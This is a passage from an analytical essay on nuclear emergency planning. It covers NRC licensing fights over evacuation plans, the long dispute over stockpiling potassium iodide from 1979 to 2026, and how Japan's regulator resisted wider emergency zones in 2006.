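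The staff report also notes that the NRC had no authority over the states, which were responsible for protecting people outside the plant fence. This helps explain why few state plans were adequate. But the agency could have assigned more of its own people to emergency planning, where only three professionals out of its 2,500 employees worked.

The lack of authority was also partly deliberate. States submitted plans voluntarily before 1979, and Bagdasarian reports that Congress had feared that requiring approval of these plans would let hostile legislatures or agencies block plants. Members of Congress could have had that worry even if no resident ever noticed an emergency plan.

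Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), dated their report *Areas Around Nuclear Facilities Should Be Better Prepared For Radiological Emergencies* two days after the accident began, so hindsight had little chance to affect it. The auditors visited 11 nuclear facilities and sent questionnaires to all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Most of the facilities seemed prepared for radioactive releases within their own boundaries, but the auditors were less sure that the public would be adequately protected if a release went further.

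The difference between emergency planning inside and outside the plant has several possible explanations. Neighbours do not see a drill in a control room, so it cannot alarm them. The siting rules allowed for small accidents, which the plant's own staff would handle. The NRC could give orders to a power company but not to a county. The auditors' findings confirm that the difference existed before anyone was looking for someone to blame, but they do not establish its cause.

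### How a licence condition became a veto

In 1980 Congress and the NRC largely adopted the licence condition that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had proposed, but they did not require the emergency plan to come from the state. Bagdasarian explains that federal law also accepted a plan from local governments or, if neither they nor the state produced one, from the power company, as long as the plan gave reasonable assurance that people nearby would be safe.

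The new emergency planning zones extended about 10 miles for exposure to a radioactive cloud and 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Inside the 10-mile zone, residents had to receive instructions every year, and emergency workers had to train and hold drills. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judged the plans for the area outside the plant fence, and the NRC decided on the licence.

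Five years after the accident, state and local governments had tested emergency plans in exercises for all 54 operating sites, according to GAO's *Further Actions Needed To Improve Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* (1984). FEMA had formally approved the plans for only 24 sites, so the other 30 were operating without its approval. Some state and local governments had trouble funding their plans. Most officials the auditors interviewed thought the power companies should pay most of the cost, but they often disagreed about how much and for what.

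Other communities deliberately held up their part in the planning to delay or stop the plants, because they believed that nobody could adequately protect the public in an accident. Neither FEMA nor the NRC could order them to take part. The NRC could refuse or suspend the company's licence, but GAO found the agency reluctant to do so because it did not want to penalise companies for something outside their control.

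Shoreham, a new reactor on Long Island, became the best-known case. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could get people out safely and refused to adopt one. Its reason was that the roads off the island all lead west towards New York City. The state government sided with the county. The Long Island Lighting Company then wrote its own plan, which gave its employees jobs that police and county officials would normally do.

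The reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, were already running when Rockland County withdrew from emergency planning in 1982. The next year the NRC threatened to shut them down over gaps in the plans, but it let them keep running after the state agreed to take the county's place in the planning. This case and the 30 sites that lacked approval suggest that the planning requirement was a much more serious obstacle for a plant awaiting its licence than for one that already had it.

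Bagdasarian names Massachusetts, New York and Ohio as states that blocked plants by refusing to plan. He also lists laws in eleven other states that require officials to prepare plans or help with them, so only a minority of states refused. Still, a few refusals can defeat a rule that needs everyone's cooperation. If four counties surround a plant and each independently has a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all four cooperate is only 81%.

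The NRC could license a plant with an imperfect plan if the faults were not significant for that plant, if somebody would promptly make up for them, or if there were other compelling reasons. In early 1987 it went further and tentatively approved a proposal to license Shoreham and Seabrook without state-approved evacuation plans. Part of the 10-mile zone around Seabrook, a new plant in New Hampshire, lay in Massachusetts, which would not cooperate.

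The final rule followed that November. It let the NRC evaluate a company's own plan on the assumption that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency and would probably follow the plan. Seabrook received its full licence in 1990. Shoreham received one in 1989, but the company had already agreed to give up the plant, which never operated commercially.

If a plant's licence depends on an emergency plan and the plan depends on a county's cooperation, the county can stop the plant. This gives a regulator a reason to resist preparedness duties besides fear of alarming the public. A regulator that considers the plant safe, or wants its own decisions to stand, will see the county's power as a fault in the rule, even if it has no objection to sirens and drills.

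Under the 1987 rule, residents still received yearly instructions and workers still held drills, but a county could no longer block a plant's licence just by refusing to take part in emergency planning. Officials who mainly feared alarming residents would probably have cut back the measures residents can see. The rule is therefore reasonably good evidence that, by then, the NRC worried more about opponents' power to veto a plant than about frightening the neighbours.

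The rule did not refute the counties' objection. It assumed that officials would be willing to cooperate in an emergency, but Suffolk County had also argued that the roads could not carry everybody. A company plan that nobody has rehearsed with the local police may be only symbolic.

The auditors found signs that cooperative communities had symbolic plans too. FEMA and the NRC let states and power companies write the scenarios for emergency exercises, and FEMA set no minimum for what a scenario had to test. According to GAO, FEMA approved some plans after exercises too limited to show whether the response would work, and in several cases judged preparations adequate without evidence that anyone had corrected faults found in earlier exercises. FEMA's interim guidelines on sirens and other alerts included no check on whether people knew how to respond.

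Blame avoidance could explain these approvals, but so could FEMA's lack of authority. The agency could only encourage others to take part, and strict assessments might have driven away the communities it relied on. FEMA was also building a system to track uncorrected faults, which is some evidence against blame avoidance.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The pressure to loosen emergency planning now comes mostly from a wish to build more reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency published its most comprehensive proposal on 1 July 2026, and Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes it as a 553-page package of 17 measures. According to the magazine, it responds to three specific demands in the order, on design changes during construction,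 realistic safety thresholds and the length of renewed licences. Emergency planning was not one of these demands, and the NRC's staff added it along with other changes they wanted.

A petitioner had separately asked the agency for a rule under which protective actions in a nuclear emergency would be likely to do more good than harm, counting the harm of the actions themselves. Long evacuations can kill people, especially frail residents moved out of care homes. According to PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025), a commercial summary of the NRC's July 2025 notice, the petitioner estimated that in one scenario prolonged displacement would cause 12 times as many deaths among the public as radiation would, and 15 times as many among elderly people in care.

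For other scenarios, the petitioner's estimates ranged from 24 to 600 times for the public and from 30 to 750 times for the elderly, so the result depends heavily on the assumed accident. The NRC nonetheless accepted that studies have found extra deaths among vulnerable people after long displacements, and it agreed to consider the matter in a rulemaking.

It also agreed to reconsider the timing of warnings. Plants must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and they normally recommend protective action in the same period. The requirement comes from an assumption that a release could begin within half an hour, which newer analyses may not support. More time might improve the decision but would leave less time to act on it if the release came early.

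The deaths from evacuation are a serious reason to change what officials do in an emergency, but a weaker reason to prepare less. Authorities that have planned for a 10-mile zone can still tell people to stay indoors, move only the residents of one valley, or give a care home time to arrange ambulances. Officials without a plan have fewer choices and, judging by Three Mile Island, may order a large evacuation in a hurry. The petition's argument is therefore strongest as a case for better plans, including the tools that the NRC said it would consider for weighing radiation against the harm of moving people.

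The July 2026 proposal would change the plans themselves. The NRC already has a performance-based framework for small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and some facilities that produce no power. Under this framework, a plant shows that its emergency arrangements work and gets fewer detailed instructions about what they must contain. The proposal would open this option to every type of reactor. The NRC's announcement describes "more flexible, risk-informed emergency planning zones tailored to each facility's design" (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine adds that plants would have more freedom over exercises before start-up, alert and notification systems, and changes to their plans.

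The NRC argues that requirements should be proportional to the danger. A reactor that holds a hundredth of the radioactive material of a large one may not need the same 10-mile zone. The agency also argues that the option would reduce the exemptions it has to grant and make licensing more predictable for developers. It would keep its central test of reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures. It says authorities could still extend their response beyond the zone if conditions required it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package as a whole "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

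Critics raised their main objection in 2023, when the NRC adopted the framework for smaller reactors. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, objected that an emergency planning zone could shrink to the plant's boundary, leaving no special duty to plan for the people outside. The size of the zone would depend on the developer's estimates of how a new design might fail, and new designs have little operating history to check those estimates against.

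That objection recalls the 2-mile zone at Three Mile Island, which also came from a calculation of how well the safeguards would work. The newer method uses a considerably stricter dose threshold. Under the 2023 rule, the zone must cover the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem in 96 hours, compared with 25 rem under the old siting rule. But any such calculation depends on which accidents it includes. The AEC thought its treatment of Class 9 accidents was realistic, and the 2026 package would also focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Much will therefore depend on which risks the NRC considers credible.

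The NRC's published reasons do not mention public alarm, and the proposal is easier to explain by cost and political pressure. However, smaller zones would remove the problem the agency faced at Shoreham, because a county would have no plan to withhold if the zone ended at the plant's fence. Plants might also no longer need measures such as siren networks and off-site exercises. Neighbours can see these measures, so dropping them could serve either the older motives or a wish to save money, and the proposal alone is not enough to tell which.

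The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also changed the agency's mandate, directing it to support the wider availability of nuclear power for economic and security reasons. In its announcement, the NRC describes its purpose as protecting public health and safety and regulating nuclear materials, "including enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". Safety still comes first in that description, and unlike the AEC, the agency does not build or own reactors. But Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from promotion, and that separation is now less complete.

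Public comment on the main proposal closed on 31 August 2026. The NRC is taking comments until 9 November on another proposal, which covers licensing, decommissioning and the oversight of operating plants. In July Nieh said he aimed to have the commissioners review a final version of the main rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

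## Potassium iodide in the United States, 1979 to 2026

Evacuation plans gave hostile counties a way to block reactors, so it is hard to tell whether NRC officials disliked the plans or the power they gave the counties. Potassium iodide should be a simpler case. A tablet costs about 20 cents and keeps for years, and the FDA had declared the drug safe and effective before Three Mile Island. The NRC still argued for more than twenty years about whether the public should have it. Memoranda, transcripts and vote sheets from that argument record many of the officials' reasons.

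### The staff change their minds, 1979 to 1985

In 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, a study group of the American Physical Society urged the NRC to adopt a national policy of stockpiling drugs that protect the thyroid. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1980 that the agency had not followed up on this. The President's commission on the accident also recommended stockpiles in 1979, and this time the NRC agreed. According to Crane, it declared that November that it intended to require supplies near every nuclear plant.

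The NRC's staff, the career officials who advise its commissioners, were less keen, and their reasons kept changing. Von Hippel reports that they began with side effects. In July 1979 Harold Denton, who ran reactor regulation, was asked why the staff disagreed with the finding that radioactive iodine was a greater risk than the drug. He gave no grounds for disagreeing, and suggested instead that people facing more than 1 rem to the thyroid might be better off evacuating. An NRC report had calculated that a large release would give thyroid doses of 130 rem at 90 miles, about the distance from Three Mile Island to Washington, and 30 rem at 160 miles, about the distance to New York. Denton's alternative to a cheap tablet could therefore have meant emptying either city within hours. Early in 1980 the staff turned to cost, with a study that found the drug "only marginally cost-effective at best".

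They had not yet settled on that view. In September 1980 they proposed asking FEMA to study a single national stockpile, and in 1982 they recommended a draft federal policy in favour of stockpiling. Crane reports that they withdrew the recommendation three weeks later and offered to write a new paper saying the drug was less cost-effective than they had thought. A memo explaining what changed in those three weeks would be better evidence of their motives than most of the surviving records.

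The staff made their full case to the commissioners on 22 November 1983. *Review of Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) on Stockpiling Potassium Iodide*, by Speis, Congel and colleagues, reproduces parts of the transcript. The staff estimated that preventing one thyroid nodule would save $20,000 in treatment and lost work but cost about $10 million. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, could not see how a 20-cent pill came to cost $10 million. At 20 cents each, the estimate implied buying 50 million tablets for every nodule prevented, because the staff thought it so unlikely that anyone would need them. One official compared the tablets to a cheap insurance policy that pays out only if a stampeding elephant kills the holder. Palladino said the argument "doesn't satisfy me as an individual".

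He also pointed out that the staff had once supported the drug. William Dircks, the agency's executive director, replied that the NRC had taken some positions quickly after Three Mile Island, under a good deal of pressure, and that it was more rational and sometimes more courageous to question them. His reply is consistent with either a fear of alarming the public or a change of mind after looking at the figures.

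FEMA published the federal policy in July 1985. It recommended the drug for emergency workers and for people in institutions such as hospitals and prisons, who might have to stay behind in an evacuation. For everyone else, it said a nationwide requirement "would not be worthwhile", although states could decide otherwise. So the government was already planning in public for a release large enough to need the drug. This suggests that neither overconfidence nor fear of the message the drug would send is a complete explanation, though few people living nearby would have noticed tablets stored in these institutions.

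### What the arithmetic left out

The staff's result depended on how likely a large release was and how much they valued preventing thyroid damage. Their 1980 study assumed that about 100 American reactors would together produce a large release of radioactive iodine once in a thousand years. Von Hippel traced this figure to the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. In January 1979, before the accident, the commissioners had announced that they no longer considered that study's overall risk estimate reliable. Relying on the figure was a serious fault, but correcting it might not have changed the staff's conclusion. If they had assumed that accidents were ten times as likely, the cost of preventing a thyroid nodule would have fallen from $10 million to $1 million, which was still 50 times what they thought preventing one was worth.

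Crane found a mistake in the other number, the $20,000 per nodule. The NRC's own sources assumed that 40% of nodules would be cancerous and that 10% of those cancers would be fatal, which meant one death for every 25 nodules. One of the briefers later admitted to him that the $20,000 covered only nonfatal nodules. In a 1984 memorandum for the agency's general counsel, Crane expressed "serious doubts" about the analysis. Dircks answered that the drug would not pay for itself unless preventing a nodule was worth at least $300,000. Even if one nodule in ten were fatal and a death were valued at $1 million, the benefit would rise only to $120,000. At one death in 25, a death would have to be valued at about $7 million for the tablets to break even, so correcting the error did not overturn the staff's conclusion on their own assumptions.

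In the formal dissent he filed in June 1989, Crane argued more broadly that money spent on treatment is a poor measure of illness. He described patients who take medicine for life, become exhausted when they have to stop it before scans, and spend days alone in a hospital room with paper on the floor to catch their radioactive footprints. A family would presumably pay much more than the surgeon's bill to avoid all this. He also thought the sum at stake was absurdly small. He estimated that tablets for the entire American population would cost about $25 million, less than the government had paid for the NRC's office building.

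In May 1983 a subcommittee of the NRC's independent reactor-safety advisers remarked that the agency had not weighed costs against benefits for other emergency measures, and asked whether sirens and drills would pass the same test. Speis and colleagues, the panel that reviewed Crane's dissent, added cancers, deaths and underactive thyroids to the calculation and still found that stockpiling was clearly not worth its cost. But they acknowledged that the emergency planning rules rested on "prudence" and that nobody had ever justified them by a rigorous analysis of cost and benefit.

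The NRC therefore did apply a stricter test to tablets than to sirens. This doesn't show that officials were afraid of what tablets would imply about the risk of an accident, since sirens are at least as public. The panel's stated reason was that the drug protects people much less than other available measures, such as evacuation, which sirens make easier. The panel also argued that Soviet children got their high thyroid doses mainly from contaminated milk, which American authorities could replace with milk from elsewhere. These are reasonable grounds for preferring sirens if the agency could afford only one, but it could easily have afforded both.

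In 1992, the consulting firm S. Cohen & Associates did a more detailed study for the NRC. *Proposed Federal Policy Regarding Use of Potassium Iodide After a Severe Accident* (Callan, 1997) describes how the firm calculated thyroid doses by age, sex and distance for four types of accident at the Surry plant in Virginia, then put money values on the resulting illnesses. Stockpiling would cost $2.22 for each dollar of harm avoided if it covered everyone within 5 miles, and $81.80 if it covered everyone within 50 miles. The ratio rises because a 50-mile circle has 100 times the area of a 5-mile one, so far more people need tablets, while the dose each person might receive falls with distance.

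Almost no change in the assumptions would reverse the 50-mile result. The 5-mile result is close enough to break-even that a somewhat higher probability of an accident, or a higher monetary value on health, would reverse it, and the NRC had never known the probability of a severe accident that precisely. However, Callan pointed out that in the worst accident people close to the plant could receive fatal doses to the whole body, which no thyroid drug would prevent. The tablets might therefore do least good where the cost-benefit calculation favoured them most. Crane replied in his dissent that people did not have to choose between tablets and evacuation, because they could take a tablet and leave.

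### The tied vote of 1994

In 1989 the American Thyroid Association asked the federal agencies to keep a central stockpile of potassium iodide. Government health officials met with experts the following July and saw no compelling reason to change the policy. The NRC's staff then changed sides again. In November 1993 and March 1994 they recommended making the drug available to the states as a matter of prudence, even though their own consultants had found that it did not pay for itself. The staff also said that stockpiling would probably cost less than continuing to study the question.

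The commission had only four members at the time, and they split evenly on *Addendum to SECY-93-318 Re-evaluation of Policy Regarding Use of Potassium Iodide* (NRC, 1994). The chairman, Ivan Selin, and Commissioner Rogers voted for the change without giving reasons on their vote sheets. Commissioners de Planque and Remick voted against, and under the NRC's rules a tie left the policy as it was. According to the memorandum recording the outcome, all four considered the need for the drug "very remote" and its cost within 5 miles relatively low, and Rogers thought it prudent for the government to assure a supply.

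De Planque wrote the only detailed explanation, and Remick endorsed it. She found that the new analyses supported the 1985 policy, because the drug cost more than it was worth and was extremely unlikely to be useful. She thought states should be free to choose for themselves, and that the NRC should not pay because it had never bought emergency equipment for anyone. She did not mention public alarm. An official who wanted to avoid alarming the public would have reason not to say so, but de Planque also asked the staff to write a "user-friendly" brochure telling local authorities and the general public about the drug, including that people could buy the tablets without a prescription. This suggests that she was probably not trying to keep the subject quiet.

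Most states with nuclear plants didn't want a federal stockpile of the tablets either. When a survey in mid-1994 asked their radiation officials whether they favoured one, 25 of the 32 said no. Their main reason, according to Callan, was that their states' policies did not include the drug for the general public. Many also worried about delivering it in time and about being sued if somebody misused it.

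The survey is good evidence that the NRC was not blocking many states that wanted potassium iodide, but weaker evidence that the states had judged the matter independently. Their main reason was that they had no such policy already, and the federal government had been advising them for nine years that a requirement would not be worthwhile. Crane recalled an official from a large state who opposed stockpiling partly because losing one's thyroid "is not life-threatening". He blamed such views on the NRC's failure to explain the disease.

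### Tablets for terrorists' victims

In September 1995 Crane petitioned the NRC, as a private citizen, to include potassium iodide in its emergency planning rules alongside evacuation and sheltering. By then the White House had ordered federal agencies to prepare for terrorist attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the NRC had a seat on the group that listed the medicines to stockpile. The group considered potassium iodide less vital than vaccines or antidotes to nerve gas, but Callan reports that the NRC was "instrumental" in getting it onto the list in a June 1996 report. The NRC still had not changed its policy on potassium iodide for reactor accidents.

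The implied-risk objection predicts this pattern, because stockpiling the drug for a terrorist attack does not imply that reactors are unsafe. But Callan gives a reason unrelated to reputation. An attack could come without warning in the middle of a large city, and the group had imagined attacks in which people could neither leave nor shelter. A nuclear plant is in a known place, and its neighbours have an evacuation plan. An honest comparison of benefits and drawbacks could therefore favour the drug for attacks but not for reactor accidents.

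The order of events further weakens the comparison. In 1993 and 1994 the staff recommended tablets for people living near reactors, but two commissioners blocked the recommendations. When the staff argued for the drug in 1996, they were asking for much the same thing they had already requested for reactors.

Their later handling of the terrorism stockpile reflects less well on them. In 1997 they told the commissioners that the stockpile, together with an offer to buy tablets for any state that asked, substantially met Crane's concerns without anyone having to change an emergency plan. They added that tablets already bought for the Olympics and the political conventions meant the drug would arrive faster than it had at Three Mile Island. That was true, but Three Mile Island was a low standard. The commissioners later learned that delivery from the national stockpile could take up to 12 hours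 and that almost none of the drug was going into it, so a state could not have counted on it in a reactor accident.

### A promise made, withdrawn and restored, 1997 to 2001

On 30 June 1997 the commissioners unanimously endorsed the offer to buy tablets for the states. Crane quotes the announcement as "The NRC will provide the funding." In November Crane expected another tie, so as a compromise he offered to accept a rule that only required states to consider the drug, provided the NRC recommended it and paid for it. He thought no sensible state would then refuse, but he later called this tactic foolish.

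In March 1998, the staff advised the commissioners to reject even that. Callan (1998), in *Staff Options for Resolving a Petition for Rulemaking*, warned that a new rule would take more than two staff-years and that states might treat the words "reasonable and prudent" as an order. Crane objected that the technical paper accompanying this advice quoted the side effects of a far more concentrated prescription drug and left out the FDA's finding that the tablets were safe. In June, all four commissioners rejected the staff's recommendation, at least in part. In September, they told the staff to withdraw the technical paper and revise it substantially.

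In April 1999 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the offer to fund tablets for individual states and to support regional federal stockpiles instead. Crane blames Jeffrey Merrifield, who had joined the commission in October 1998 and opposed the funding. But Merrifield had only one vote, so at least two commissioners who had supported the offer in June 1998 must have changed their minds. NRC's *Final Amendments to 10 CFR 50.47* (2000), a record of the commissioners' later votes, includes Merrifield's explanation. He thought that states should pay for local stockpiles, because long-standing federal policy left such planning measures to them, and that a federal reserve would protect people whose states had refused to stockpile.

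Lack of money explains little of this. The staff had expected requests of about $50,000 a year for three years, and they knew of no state that had rejected the drug because it couldn't afford it. The NRC later set aside $400,000 for regional stockpiles, enough for 2 million tablets by Commissioner Edward McGaffigan's calculation. The chairman, Richard Meserve, who joined after the 1999 vote, wrote that his colleagues had feared open-ended demands from the states. He pointed out that a cap on spending could have dealt with that.

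FEMA objected strongly. Its director, James Lee Witt, complained of an "abrupt retreat from repeated promises", and the agency argued that regional stockpiles would complicate emergency planning without strengthening it. In theory, an agency that licenses a hazard would resist a measure that the emergency agency wants, and this dispute partly fits that pattern. But FEMA had shown little enthusiasm for the drug a few years earlier, and a federal subcommittee cited its lack of support as one reason not to stockpile. By 1999 the two agencies disagreed mostly about where the tablets should go and who should buy them.

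In December 2000 all five commissioners approved the rule requiring states to consider potassium iodide. Meserve, McGaffigan and Nils Diaz also outvoted Merrifield and Greta Dicus to restore the money for state stockpiles. McGaffigan called the American position "one of the most pronounced deviations from world practice" in the NRC's work and wrote that he found the resistance difficult to understand. He wanted the tablets even though he supported nuclear power and believed that reactors were becoming safer.

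The rule required very little of states. According to the NRC's *Consideration of Potassium Iodide in Emergency Plans* (2001), a state could comply by reading the notice and deliberating briefly, which the agency estimated might take as little as a week of one official's time. The state did not have to report in writing, and the NRC would not check on it again. In describing the benefit, however, the NRC quoted Crane's comparison of the drug to insurance against a catastrophe, the same comparison its staff had ridiculed in 1983.

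### After September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 came five months after the rule took effect. In December the commissioners unanimously approved the staff paper *Status of Potassium Iodide Activities* (NRC, 2001), and the agency offered states two free tablets for each person living within 10 miles of a reactor. More than twenty states eventually accepted. A new federal policy replaced the 1985 one in January 2002 but still left the choice to the states.

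Many states that had opposed a federal stockpile in 1994 accepted tablets a few years later. If the staff were right that money had never been the obstacle, free supplies alone probably did not persuade them. The attacks made a large release seem more likely, and they gave states a reason to accept the drug that did not imply a local plant was unsafe. The states' decision is therefore consistent with both an honest reassessment of the risk and the implied-risk objection.

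Congress tried to extend the drug's availability to 20 miles in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, but the extension never took effect. In January 2008 President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, used a waiver in the law, arguing that evacuation and keeping contaminated food off the market would protect people between 10 and 20 miles out better than the drug would. The NRC's staff had given much the same reasons since the 1980s.

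The Fukushima accident of March 2011 led the NRC to set up a task force and tell it to consider emergency preparedness and, specifically, protective actions. Crane, by then long retired, criticised the task force's report in *Memorandum to Commission on Fukushima Task Force and KI*, which the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert published. He pointed out that the report itself counted potassium iodide as a protective action, and he listed questions about the drug that he thought were obvious ones for such an inquiry.

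States still decide whether to provide potassium iodide, and they are still required to consider it only for people in the emergency planning zone. If the changes the NRC proposed in July 2026 allow a plant's zone to end at its fence, nobody will live in the zone, and the state won't have to consider tablets for any residents near that plant.

### Who said the public would be alarmed?

The claim that officials refused the tablets for fear of alarming people comes mostly from the officials' critics. Von Hippel made it most clearly in 1980, when he wrote that visible preparation might convince the public that a large release was "not only possible but probable". He offered this as a possible explanation, based on the AEC's history of promoting nuclear power, and quoted no official who had said it. Versions of the argument have since appeared on websites that help people buy the tablets, and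 the owners of these sites gain if readers distrust the government. One of the sites hosts Crane's essays, although Crane mainly blamed bad analysis and industry pressure.

Senators Alan Simpson and Joseph Lieberman wrote to the NRC in April 1994 that there was some concern about a "negative public perception" if the government taught people about potassium iodide, without saying who held it. The agency filed their letter with its press release on the tied vote (NRC, 1994). The senators had seen no evidence of panic in the countries that provided the drug, or in Alabama, Tennessee and Arizona, which had distributed it or planned to. But nobody seems to have looked very hard for such evidence, and residents can easily overlook tablets kept at an evacuation centre, as in Alabama and Tennessee.

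One first-hand statement comes closer. In 1983 Eugene Saenger, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, commented on the staff's proposal on behalf of the National Council on Radiation Protection. He noted the enormous investments in unfinished nuclear plants and the public's great concern about safety, and wrote that at such a time it did "not seem useful to engage in debates" between government agencies about protecting the thyroid. This is a version of the implied-risk objection, and the NRC's staff passed Saenger's advice on to the commissioners. But he was an outside adviser, and he objected more to a public quarrel than to the tablets. He also gave a technical reason to think the staff had overestimated how many tablets they would need.

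After the 1983 briefing, at least one staff member similarly told Crane that the drug was a good idea technically but that opponents might use it to hold up operating licences. Crane noted that this may have been only a personal opinion. The fear was realistic, since Suffolk County refused that same year to plan for an accident at Shoreham. An official with this fear would have resisted the tablets even if they frightened no one living near a plant, as long as a lawyer could demand them at a hearing.

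The NRC knew that people might take the measure as a sign that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought. When it granted Crane's petition in July 1998, it said in its press release (NRC, 1998) that it was acting on European experience after Chernobyl, not on "any new insights about risks" at American plants. In the 2001 rule, it warned readers not to conclude that reactors were less safe than previously thought, and Meserve said much the same in his vote. Officials usually deny an inference only when they expect somebody to draw it. But in both years they approved the measure and added the denial, so by then the worry was not strong enough to stop them.

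Some state officials had the opposite fear. They told the NRC that tablets would give people a false sense of security and that some might stay at home when they should leave. An official could worry about both complacency and panic, but one who seriously expected complacency could not also have expected the same tablets to cause a general panic.

The industry's opposition is easier to document. Twenty power companies wrote against Crane's original petition, and 14 opposed each of the later versions. According to Callan's 1998 summary of the letters, the companies and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued that evacuation protects every organ, that an American accident would not resemble Chernobyl, and that giving the drug to schoolchildren would require parental consent and medical staff. They wanted states to decide for themselves, though some companies worried that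 states would pass the cost on to them. The summary contains nothing about alarming the public.

These letters confirm that the industry opposed the drug, but not that it exerted the "unrelenting political pressure" Crane described. The commissioners overruled the companies in 1998 and 2000, but the companies still got much of what they wanted, because the rule did not require them to buy tablets and left states free to refuse.

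In 1979 the staff were already resisting potassium iodide because of its side effects. The cost-benefit study appeared only the next year, after that argument had failed. If the staff had honestly weighed the costs from the beginning, their calculations should have come before their objections. The order suggests that some of them disliked the idea for another reason, which could as easily have been confidence in their reactors as fear of how the neighbours would react. By 1994 the calculations did come first, and de Planque voted against the drug because of them. The staff who had commissioned the study read the same figures and recommended buying the tablets.

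## Internal documents: Japan's emergency zones before Fukushima

In the American record, most claims that officials feared alarming the public come from critics or from witnesses who spoke after an accident. Japan's nuclear regulator expressed this fear itself in a letter in April 2006, almost five years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The regulator asked another public body to stop discussing wider emergency zones because the discussion could make people anxious.

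The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA described itself as independent of the ministry's energy agency in *５年間の発展と今後の課題* (2006), a review of its first five years. In 2007, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed that NISA was effectively independent, because the law required the minister to put safety before promotion, but suggested making the separation clearer in law.

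The letter went to the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office. The commission checked NISA's work and wrote the national guidelines on emergency planning, but it did not license plants. Theory predicts that two such bodies would come into conflict.

The commission's existing guideline set an emergency planning zone of 8 to 10 km around each plant. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion*, a chapter of the final report by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, explains the basis for this distance. The commission assumed that half the iodine in the reactor core and all of certain gases would escape into the containment building. It also assumed that the building would stay intact and leak only slowly through filters, which would stop solid particles such as caesium. The old American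 siting rule had also assumed an intact building. Studies of severe accidents had already estimated releases so large that people outside the zone would need to shelter.

The IAEA was proposing two zones for large reactors. Within about 5 km, people would leave as soon as operators knew that the core was damaged or likely to be. Waiting for a release could leave too little time, because operators can usually detect core damage early but can't easily predict when a containment building will fail. Between about 5 and 30 km, authorities would plan before any accident, measure radiation during one, and move people out of areas where the readings were too high.

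### The exchange of 2006

The commission's working group on the guideline first met on 29 March 2006, and within a month NISA wanted it to stop. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents* quotes a late April letter in which NISA wrote that the discussion "could cause confusion in society and increase anxiety among Japanese citizens about nuclear safety". NISA also mentioned that new guidelines might increase government financial support and insisted that Japan's arrangements had no particular problem.

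According to the Investigation Committee, NISA argued that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan and would not last long if it happened, so nobody needed to leave the inner 5 km immediately. NISA also thought that an inner zone would force communities to consider moving homes and the "offsite centre", the local command post for a nuclear emergency. It thought people would then conclude that the existing zone was inadequate and feel less safe. This last argument is a nearly pure example of the implied-risk objection, and the commission did not find it rational.

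The two bodies' senior officials met over lunch on 25 May. Shizuyo Kusumi, a member of the commission, later told the inquiry that NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, had said "Don't wake a sleeping child". The public, he went on, was finally reassured after the JCO accident, so why stir up anxiety again? (JCO was a company that made nuclear fuel. An uncontrolled chain reaction at its plant killed two people in 1999, and Japan passed a special law on nuclear emergencies the same year.)

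Kusumi belonged to the body Hirose was opposing, so her account needs support, and a memo from NISA's files partly provides it. Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones* describes a meeting of senior NISA officials held just before the lunch. One official argued that Japan's emergency planning was far behind international standards and that the 1999 law had major flaws. Hirose wanted to keep the existing system for at least another ten years or so. The memo confirms his opposition but gives a different reason for it. He seems to have worried about damaging relations with the local governments that hosted plants, because NISA relied on them in an emergency.

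In June NISA rebuked the commission's staff in writing for starting the review on their own, calling this careless and "extremely regrettable". The working group carried on in August, but in November its members decided that the existing guideline was good enough. The revised text stated that sheltering or evacuating people before a release could also be effective, but mentioned the inner zone only in an appendix.

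The commission had other reasons for giving way besides NISA's complaints. The inner zone depended on emergency action levels, which are the readings or events at a plant that operators use to decide when to declare each class of emergency. Japan had no such system, and the commission reasonably doubted that the zone would work without one. It also argued, less convincingly, that Japanese drills already included evacuation before a release. Those drills covered a radius of only 1 to 3 km and assumed that the containment building would hold. They included early evacuation partly because residents would not accept a scenario in which they left after the release.

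Accounts also differ on how much the commission wanted the outer zone. Asahi reports that the working group meant to replace the old zone with both of the new ones. The Investigation Committee found that members rarely discussed the outer zone because they thought it was much the same as the old one. The minutes support the committee's finding. The commission's staff had told the panel that the old zone had "sufficient leeway", and no member had proposed reconsidering its size. *Gov’t nuclear commission failed to expand antidisaster zone in 2006* (2011), a Kyodo News story carried by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, reported the minutes in May 2011. They were the first part of this history to become public.

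Anyone who read only those minutes would have blamed the decision on overconfidence. NISA's role became public in March 2012, when the commission released the messages and Asahi obtained documents under Japan's disclosure laws. The Japan Times concluded from the messages that NISA's repeated complaints had caused the commission's inaction. The complaints probably contributed a good deal to it, at least for the inner zone, but the commission might have left the outer boundary unchanged even without pressure.

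### The companies' objections and the accident

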